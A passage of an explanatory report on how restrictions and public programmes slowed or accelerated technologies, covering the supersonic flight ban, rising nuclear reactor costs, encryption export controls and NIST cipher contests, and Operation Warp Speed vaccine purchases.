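Fuel and operating costs were probably enough to prevent large sales of Concorde. More production would have made the aircraft cheaper to build but would not have reduced drag much. The ban may have done more harm to later designs. In 2003 American engineers reshaped the nose of a fighter jet and showed in flight that this softened the boom, but the ban still applied to quiet aircraft. The FAA proposed take-off and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994. It proposed limits again in 2020, then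 decided to wait for an international standard. Investors therefore had to guess what the rules would eventually require. The ban could have delayed a quiet airliner by up to two decades after 2003 if this uncertainty kept investors away, but it caused no delay if they stayed away because of fuel costs.

### Lifting the ban

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set noise limits instead. A year later the FAA proposed to allow supersonic flight if the pressure change at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde's boom.

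Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, plans to meet the limit by flying over land at 1.1 to 1.3 times the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, so at these speeds, in the right weather, the shock waves bend back upwards before they reach the ground. Boom's small test aircraft has broken the sound barrier six times without an audible boom, according to National Geographic.

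NASA is testing another solution on its experimental X-59, whose long nose and unusual shape weaken the boom to a thump. On 12 June 2026, it reached its target of 1.4 times the speed of sound, at 55,000 feet, according to Scientific American's *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone* (2026). NASA will fly it over American towns and ask residents about the noise. The FAA's proposal would still prohibit any boom above 0.11 pounds, however quiet it sounded, because the agency wants more research first. An international standard for quieter booms is not due until 2031.

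The FAA stopped taking comments on its proposal on 17 August 2026, and the rule was still pending later that month, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In March, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would write the change into law by requiring the FAA to allow supersonic flight within a year, provided no boom reached the ground, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) said the FAA planned a separate proposal on noise at take-off and landing.

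Boom hopes that its airliner, Overture, will carry its first passengers around 2030. The head of United Airlines, Scott Kirby, said in October that this would happen later than 2029 (EconoTimes, 2026, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*). Boom ran the core of its engine for the first time in November and intends to use the same core in aircraft and in power generation (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Overture will also burn more fuel than ordinary airliners. Over land it would fly only about 30% to 50% faster than they do, so repeal will not give Boom the market for full-speed flights across continents that Concorde's makers wanted.

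### How reactors became more expensive

Nuclear power had a much larger market to lose than supersonic flight did. Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and accrued no interest. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) used data on 58% of all power reactors ever built to calculate how this cost changed with each doubling of the world's cumulative nuclear capacity. Costs fell at first, then began to rise in the United States in the late 1960s and in most other countries a few years later.

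| Country | Change in cost per doubling, early reactors | Change in cost per doubling, later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% |
| Germany | −28% | +82% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% |
| India | −7% | +54% |
| France | −34% | +28% |
| Canada | −27% | +23% |
| South Korea | none built | −33% |

Lang calculates that if the early American trend had continued, a reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt instead of $3,881. The lower figure is hard to believe because it is well below the price of a gas-fired power station. The early fall in costs is also partly misleading, because the first reactors were tiny and some of the saving came from building bigger ones. In the mid-1960s, American manufacturers also sold reactors at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, so utilities paid less than the real cost.

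The later rise is much better established. American overnight costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Construction took four or five years in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s it often took more than twelve. The longer construction times also increased interest costs. If a utility borrows at 10% and spends evenly during construction, interest adds about 30% to the bill over five years and more than doubles it over fourteen.

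### Safety rules, redesign and lost productivity

The number of official guides on how to design and build a reactor grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. Pielke regards such changes as the best-documented cause of rising American costs. Plants that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. The accident cannot have started the rise in costs, which began a decade earlier, and the later plants also differed in other ways. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973, and some utilities prolonged construction because they no longer needed the power.

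*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks the cost of one standard American design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in cost came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, and 28% came from the materials, labour and equipment that went into the plant itself. The 72% is not a measure of how much safety rules added, because the increase had several interrelated causes. A government database used in the study lists new rules, designs that kept changing, work that had to be redone, managers preoccupied with inspections and low morale among workers, among others. Several of these problems began with a regulation but became expensive because builders had started work before finishing the design.

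The same study found that the containment building, the thick shell that holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explain only part of the increase. At recent plants, workers' hourly output was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* therefore overstates the effect of regulation when it claims that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold.

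The experience of France and South Korea suggests that much of the rise was avoidable. France's single state-owned utility ordered long series of nearly identical reactors and usually finished them in 5.5 to 7.5 years. Costs rose only modestly within a series but jumped when the utility moved to a more complex design. South Korea's first reactor, an American import, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. The country then adopted a standard design, and by 1997 it was starting construction on reactors that cost $1,690 per kilowatt. Its latest reactors cost slightly more.

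Since costs also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power, American regulators and protesters cannot be the whole explanation. The economist Arnulf Grubler argued in 2010 that reactors had become more expensive because each generation was larger and more complicated. South Korea, with its low costs, is the best counterexample, although Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that outsiders have verified few of the cost figures from Asia. South Korea also discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so its low costs may partly reflect poor checks. But the gap between American and French costs is too large for growing complexity alone to explain. Much of it is probably due to unstable rules and the use of many different reactor designs in the United States, both of which France mostly avoided.

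### How a limit on building keeps costs high

Restrictions can go on suppressing a technology after governments relax them. Suppose a reactor costs 100 and an equivalent coal plant costs 90, but a few buyers are willing to pay extra for the reactor. If each doubling of experience cuts the reactor's cost by 10%, two doublings bring it down to 81, which is low enough to attract everyone else. A rule that adds 20 to the initial cost drives away the early buyers, so the doublings never happen. If the government repeals the rule twenty years later, the reactor still costs at least 100 and nobody orders it. Opponents can then cite that price as proof that the country lost nothing by restricting reactors.

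AI Impacts describes this process in nuclear power but is unsure how far it would apply to AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable without deploying them widely.

American reactors do not fit the example neatly, because experience was not making them cheaper. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard designs that American utilities had built in the largest numbers. Costs rose within all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest. Further reactors built under the conditions of the 1970s would probably have cost more. Experience seems to lower costs when the same organisation builds the same design repeatedly under stable rules, and the United States had lost those conditions before it stopped building.

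American utilities' orders also fell from about 40 reactors in 1973 to four in 1975, well before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. So economics explains much of the initial halt, while regulation made the unfinished plants far more expensive and gave utilities another reason not to order new ones.

### Deaths from the coal burned instead

Burning coal releases fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. Lang assumes that coal kills 60 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from air pollution, mining and other causes. If the world had kept adding 30 gigawatts of reactors a year after 1985, as it did in the mid-1980s, they would have generated about 69,000 extra terawatt-hours by 2015. If all of that electricity had replaced coal, about 4.2 million fewer people would have died. In a second scenario, construction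 keeps accelerating as it did before 1976. The world would then have had six times its actual nuclear capacity in 2015, and replacing coal would have prevented 9.5 million deaths.

Lang did not study why construction slowed, so these estimates cover losses from all causes, and policy caused only some of them. The death rate is also uncertain. A widely used European estimate of about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour reduces the 4.2 million to 1.7 million. If regulation and political opposition caused a quarter of the shortfall, they would be responsible for roughly 400,000 to a million deaths.

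Strict rules may also have prevented accidents. Radiation from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident so far, will eventually cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe, by one estimate. Even ten more such accidents would have killed fewer people than the low end of that range. But accidents also force whole towns to move, and many more reactors would have meant more of the enrichment plants that make nuclear weapons hard to control.

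Germany provides firmer evidence because it closed reactors that were already running. Within days of the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and parliament then voted to close the rest. The last three stopped in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how much each power station would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, and in the published version they estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

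Supporters of Germany's nuclear exit reply that it helped build political support for wind and solar power. If so, the closures may have saved some lives later. But Germany could have used the new wind and solar power to close coal plants first, so the closures were justified on these grounds only if voters would have refused to pay for renewables while the reactors were running.

Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and had closed its four reactors by 1990. Voters rejected a return to nuclear power by a huge majority in 2011. Italy has since imported large amounts of electricity from France, much of it nuclear, so the ban partly moved nuclear generation abroad. AI Impacts estimates, very roughly, that the countries that rejected nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion in value a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives.

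### The revival

Governments have begun to support nuclear power again. More than 30 countries have promised to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government approved a draft law that year to allow reactors again. President Trump ordered the American regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. China never stopped building reactors, and it reports that costs have fallen from about $5,200 per kilowatt for an early imported design to about $1,300. China may have more nuclear capacity than the United States within a decade, according to Pielke.

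Countries that stopped building reactors have to relearn how. The only two reactors the United States has both started and finished this century, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a government review that blamed faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and a workforce with little experience after a 30-year gap. The second reactor cost less than the first. According to the review, substantial further savings would take at least five to ten orders for the same design.

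## Encryption: failed restrictions and successful public competitions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption because it also protects spies and criminals. From 1997, the government also ran public contests to design better encryption that anyone could use for free. Unlike a reactor or an airliner, an encryption method is information that anyone with a copy can reproduce for almost nothing.

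### Why a 40-bit key is weak

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker who knows the encryption method can try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. The table assumes a machine that tests a billion keys a second. On average, it would find the right key after testing about half of the possible keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
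|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

A million such machines would try every 56-bit key in 72 seconds, but would still need hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. A government that wants to read foreign messages can therefore allow encryption but limit key length.

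### Secrecy orders in peace and war

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. This began public-key cryptography and worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and had faced little civilian competition. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional body for engineers that presenting such work at international meetings could break the arms export laws, but the academics went ahead. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on a professor's cipher device and on a voice scrambler, then lifted both within months after a public outcry.

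Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the main public-key methods by 1974. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but American academics found them independently within two to four years.

Secrecy orders had worked much better in the Second World War, as Gross found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office suspend patent applications and forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. The office issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one application in 25. At the height of the war, it imposed secrecy on more than half of the applications in fields such as cryptography and radar. It lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

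Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with others would mislead. Gross used the mass release, because an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years before it, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and checked whether the gap in later citations depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Among applicants without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940. Most of the lost follow-on inventions would have come three or four years later, after which the gap faded. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret showed no such pattern, so the officials' choices probably don't explain it. Patents did not have to list citations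 until 1947, so the study misses any earlier follow-on work.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies that had many patent applications sealed tended to stop patenting in the affected fields. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from non-secret patents.

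The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. After the orders ended, new technical words from the secret patents suddenly became more common in other patents and in books. This evidence does not show that Germany or Japan lacked the same ideas.

Wartime inventors who wanted a patent had to go through a single office, and the government was often their main customer. A professor in 1978 could build a career on publishing, without a patent. The Patent Office can still order inventions kept secret, but between 2005 and 2015 it did so for only about one application in 5,000.

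### Export controls, the Clipper chip and PGP

American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered Americans a 128-bit version and most other people a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French student found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using idle computers at research institutions. Two years later a student at Berkeley broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

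In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different kind of control, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key but let the police listen in. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's master key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary. Its cipher was secret, so outsiders could not test it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to defeat the police access. Each call carried a data field that led investigators to the right key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected the field from forgery. A computer could try about 65,000 false values and find one that passed the check, typically in under an hour. Hardly anyone except the government bought the chip, and officials had given up on it by 1996.

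Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading for free. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code of a later version in print, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

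Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and learned he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech. A federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour in May 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, so the decision never became a binding precedent. From January 2000, companies could export mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change and were losing business to foreign rivals, so the lawsuit was probably only one of the causes.

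### What the export controls achieved

The controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary browser users outside the United States by about five years, from the mid-1990s to 2000. Determined users waited much less, because they could get PGP and, from 1997, a free Australian program that upgraded the export version of Netscape to full strength. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. As with stem cells, some of the work moved abroad. Two programmers in Australia wrote the free software that became OpenSSL, which many of the world's web servers later used.

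Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much the agencies learned from the weak products. They had benefited from an earlier chokepoint, when governments bought cipher machines from a few specialised factories. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments. Once encryption became software, buyers no longer depended on these factories.

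The export controls also weakened security long after they ended. They had limited one common type of public key to 512 bits, even though public-key methods need longer keys than other ciphers. Many web servers kept accepting these keys so that old browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. More than a third of servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including many in the United States. By then, breaking a 512-bit key cost about $100 in rented computing.

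The encryption controls failed because the knowledge was already public, buyers wanted strong encryption, and foreign suppliers were ready to sell it. But they did weaken the encryption that came installed on most people's computers, and most people never looked for anything better. Export controls on AI chips avoid the problem of public knowledge, since a buyer cannot copy a chip.

### The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard

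Since 1977 the US government's own standard had been the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design with a 56-bit key. The NSA had helped shorten the key, and the government kept the reasons for parts of the design secret, so many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. No one ever found one, but the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

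The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was already looking for a replacement. It wanted a cipher that could protect sensitive government information "well into the 21st century", according to NIST's *AES Development*. In January 1997 it asked for comments on what the new standard should require, and in September it invited anyone in the world to submit a design. Each cipher had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Entrants had to publish the whole design and give up royalties if they won.

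Fifteen ciphers from twelve countries qualified in August 1998, and NIST asked the public to attack them. This drew on the skills of the entrants, who were among the world's best codebreakers and had a strong incentive to find faults in their rivals' work. At the first conference, audience members found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher soon after its designers presented it. Cryptographers found weaknesses in several others over the following months. NIST then chose five finalists (MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish) and invited another round of attacks, as Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues describe in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2001).

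Nobody broke any of the five finalists, so NIST compared them on speed, memory use and security margin. Researchers tested them on hardware ranging from smart cards to specialised chips, and NIST also published the NSA's hardware tests. In an informal poll at the last conference, in April 2000, 86 people favoured Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and 10 opposed it. NIST chose Rijndael that October, nine months after the US government had relaxed its encryption export rules. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001, just under five years after the first announcement.

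NIST later commissioned a study of the standard's economic value. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, surveyed private and government users of encryption and estimated benefits of about $251 billion against costs to NIST of $127 million, a ratio of 1,976 to 1. They reached the $251 billion by extending the survey answers to every economic sector with at least ten respondents, according to the passage quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019). NIST reported that the study's most conservative estimate was 29 to 1. At the same cost, that ratio would mean benefits of about $3.7 billion, so more than 98% of the $251 billion depends on the less cautious assumptions. Schneier, who helped to design Twofish, wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that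 he had no idea how to begin assessing the study.

The estimate also depends on what companies would have used without AES. They could have applied DES three times with different keys, which was slow but safe, or adopted one of several existing free ciphers. The contest probably did more to get everyone to use the same fast cipher than to make strong encryption available. Chip makers could then build AES into their processors, which made encryption faster still. The contest would be a very good investment even under the conservative estimate, but nobody has shown how many years the contest gained.

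A NIST standard from 2006 suggests that the public attacks mattered. It included a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that had not gone through an open contest. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA was responsible, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year.

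### The post-quantum contest

AES needs both sides to have the same key, and they usually agree on one using public-key cryptography. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use. No such machine exists yet, but an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them once one does. AES itself is already safe enough against quantum attack, according to *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) by Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

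NIST opened a second contest in 2016, received 82 submissions and narrowed them down over three rounds. Public attacks eliminated some strong candidates. Rainbow, a digital signature method, had reached the last round when a researcher broke it in early 2022 with a weekend's computing on a laptop. That July, an attack that took about an hour on one processor core broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys that NIST had kept for further study only weeks earlier. If NIST had picked a winner after two or three years, it could have standardised a method that a laptop can break.

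NIST published three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The first two rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of these problems, which it had found using unreleased versions of its Claude models (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry*, 2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that using the attack against the actual standards would take far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The attack does show that making the keys longer would add much less security than experts had believed. The group expects others to improve the attack,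 and recommends continuing the switch to the new standards while developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

Governments and companies have been bringing forward their deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (White House, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). The earlier target was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST will disallow cryptography vulnerable to quantum computers after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026).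 On 3 December 2026 Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 because AI was speeding up research on attacks (Cloudflare, 2026).

Post-quantum key agreement has spread quickly. In October 2025 it protected just over half of the traffic from human users to Cloudflare. The share was above 65% by April 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026), and about 70% by late November, according to iGuRu.gr's report on post-quantum encryption (2026). Few of those users chose it themselves. Cloudflare had switched it on for its customers in 2022, and the share grew as browser updates added support, as heise's *Cloudflare Report* explains. These figures cover only the connection between the user and Cloudflare, so little can be inferred from them about company networks, factory equipment or government archives.

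Adoption of post-quantum signatures is well behind that of post-quantum key exchange, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, even though both kinds of standard came out of the same contest on the same day. Signatures are less urgent, because nobody can forge one until a quantum computer exists that can break current schemes. They are also harder to fit into existing systems, because an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type.

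### Free certificates and the encrypted web

A website needs a certificate to encrypt its traffic. This is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificates used to cost money every year, and somebody had to install them by hand. Cloudflare began giving them to its customers in 2014. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, started issuing them free to anyone, with software that installed and renewed them automatically.

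At that time, about 40% of the pages Firefox users opened were encrypted, and four years later about 80% were. By the third quarter of 2026, encryption covered 98.9% of human web traffic to Cloudflare, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

Other developments besides free certificates also encouraged websites to encrypt. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance had alarmed many companies. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and its Chrome browser labelled all unencrypted pages "not secure" from 2018. These developments gave site owners reasons to encrypt, while free certificates removed the cost and most of the work. Because all these influences overlapped, nobody can say how much slower the change would have been without any one of them.

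Encryption was an unusually easy technology to speed up. A good design could be copied for free. Users wanted the protection, or at least did not mind having it, and a few browser makers and network companies could switch it on for everybody. Outsiders could also prove a cipher weak by breaking it, which gave NIST a clear way to reject bad contest entries. A public contest would do much less for a technology that needs new factories, or one whose benefits go mainly to people other than the buyer.

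### Limits on end-to-end encryption

Governments are again trying to restrict encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company that carries or stores their data cannot read it. Police and child-protection groups object that it hides serious crimes, including the sharing of child abuse images, even from investigators with a warrant.

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups that customers had protected in this way. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the next month instead of building a way in. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users. In the European Union, a 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages for abuse images. Member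 governments dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position in November 2025.

Most security researchers oppose such access because, as Blaze's work on the Clipper chip illustrated, building a way in for the police adds one more thing that can go wrong. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Officials who had long complained about encrypted messaging then advised people to use it.

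These restrictions are more likely to affect large numbers of people than the Clipper chip was, because a few companies now run the services that billions of people use. Apple's British customers lost a protection that most would not replace. Someone with more to hide can still easily encrypt files with free software before uploading them. But many criminals are careless and use whatever comes with the phone, so the police could still gain a good deal from such a rule.

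## Speeding up vaccines with public money and guaranteed purchases

Vaccines lack most of the features that made encryption easy to speed up. Each new one needs trials on thousands of people and a factory to make it, and many of the people it protects never pay for it. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a summary by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

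### Why vaccines arrive late

Companies usually test vaccines in three phases. Phase 1 checks basic safety, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 looks at effectiveness and common side effects in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 tests protection in hundreds or thousands more. Companies tend to finish each phase before starting the next, because later phases cost the most and many candidates fail. They also wait for good results before building a large factory. Working in this order limits their losses but adds years to development.

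Demand is also uncertain, because an outbreak may end before the vaccine is ready, as SARS did in 2003. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) adds that people in poor countries cannot pay much, and that people who skip a vaccine still benefit when others take it. Buyers also press for lower prices once a vaccine exists.

Economists call this last difficulty the hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends $500 million on research and a factory, then makes 100 million doses at $1 each. It needs $6 a dose to break even. But once it has spent the $500 million, it is better off selling at any price above $1 than leaving the factory idle, and a buyer who knows this may offer only $3. A company that expects such an offer will not invest, or will build a smaller factory.

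### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme run by its health and defence departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first doses ready by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the programme worked.

Officials backed six vaccine candidates built on three platforms, which are methods that companies can adapt to different diseases. Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make the virus's spike protein. Janssen and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and the partners Sanofi and GSK injected the protein itself, the only one of the three methods that GAO classed as proven. The mRNA vaccines were ready in December 2020, but no regulator authorised the Novavax vaccine until November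 2021 or the Sanofi one until November 2022. If the programme had backed only the proven method, it would have waited about a year longer for a vaccine.

Companies also ran the trial phases in parallel. One told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data and prepared for phase 3 in three weeks instead of the usual six months. At least half of the companies started human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. But every company collected safety data from a small group before starting a large trial, and the FDA waited for a median of two months' follow-up before authorising the first two vaccines for emergency use.

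Companies began mass production while the trials were still running, and the government carried much of the financial risk. Army engineers supervised factory construction, and officials used emergency powers to give 18 supply contracts priority. Even so, one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that normally arrived within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target.

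Chinese scientists published the SARS-CoV-2 genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and the Moderna and Pfizer mRNA vaccines both entered phase 3 trials on 27 July. The FDA authorised Pfizer's on 11 December, eleven months after the genome was published, and Moderna's a week later. The previous record was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) adds up US government spending on the two mRNA vaccines up to March 2022.

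| Purpose | Millions of dollars (2022 prices) |
|---|---|
| Research and development before 2020 | 337 |
| Clinical trials during the pandemic | 2,258 |
| Manufacturing capacity | 58 |
| Basic and applied science during the pandemic | 50 |
| Buying doses | 29,210 |
| Total | 31,912 |

The total overstates the cost of acceleration, because about half of the 2 billion doses were for other countries. The government ordered those in 2021, when the vaccines were already in use. A better figure is the roughly $13 billion that, according to GAO, the government had committed to all six candidates by the end of 2020.

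Critics say the government overpaid. *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible*, by the left-leaning Washington think tank CEPR, puts the average price at $20.69 a dose, against estimated manufacturing costs of $1 to $3. (Dividing Lalani and colleagues' $29.2 billion by 2 billion doses gives about $15, including the cheaper doses for other countries.) Manufacturing costs leave out the risk of failure that companies took before authorisation, but that risk does not justify high prices for doses ordered afterwards.

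### When it pays to build a factory early

Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and is worthless if the vaccine fails, and the vaccine has a 20% chance of working. If it works, having built early brings a gain of G. Building early pays on average if:

0.2 × G > 0.8 × $1 billion

So the gain G must exceed $4 billion. In general, for a chance of success p and a loss L if the project fails, the gain must exceed L(1 − p)/p.

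A company and a government would decide differently about whether to build vaccine capacity early, because they count different gains. If early production earns the company an extra $2 billion in profit, it should wait. The public gain is much larger. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimates that capacity to vaccinate another billion people a year was worth $989 billion if available in April 2021 and $576 billion if available in July. Having it three months earlier was therefore worth about $413 billion. Even if that much capacity had cost $20 billion, building it early would have been worthwhile with a chance of success as low as 5%.

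Backing several candidates raises the chance that at least one works. With six independent candidates, each with a 20% chance of working, it is 74%. But if all six use the same platform, one flaw could make them all fail, which is why Warp Speed spread its money across several platforms. Each added candidate also raises the chance by less than the one before. If one working vaccine were enough, the sixth factory would matter only if its own vaccine worked and the other five failed, a chance of 6.6%. The gain from building it early would then have to exceed about $14 billion to justify the cost. In practice, a second or third vaccine was also valuable because no single company could supply everyone.

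*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) concludes that buyers who want speed should pay for factories directly and take on most of the risk of failure. A contract for a fixed number of doses gives a company little reason to hurry. Castillo and colleagues point out that the company can earn the same revenue and save money by building a small factory and filling the order slowly.

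### What a month was worth

Castillo and colleagues started from the International Monetary Fund's estimate that the pandemic would cost the world $12 trillion in output over 2020 and 2021, or $500 billion a month. They doubled this figure to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. They measured vaccine production in courses, each a full set of doses for one person, and estimated how much harm different levels of production would prevent over two years.

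| Courses a year (billions) | Benefit (trillions of dollars) | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 66 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 34 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 23 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 18 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 14 |

The economists took 3 billion courses as roughly the existing capacity, which makes each course worth about $5,800, while governments were paying $6 to $40. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists on the study, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that if advance purchases had raised capacity from 2 billion courses to 3 billion, those purchases were worth $2.4 trillion. He thought governments had spent perhaps $20 billion on vaccines.

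Several of these economists had advised governments to make such purchases, so they were partly judging their own advice. In their model, vaccination ends the harm, but later variants infected many vaccinated people, and some economies recovered before most of their citizens had received a dose. These are reasons to discount the $2.4 trillion estimate, but even a tenth of it would be twelve times what Tabarrok thought governments had spent. Lalani and colleagues cite a separate estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 20 million deaths in their first year, an average of more than 1.6 million a month.

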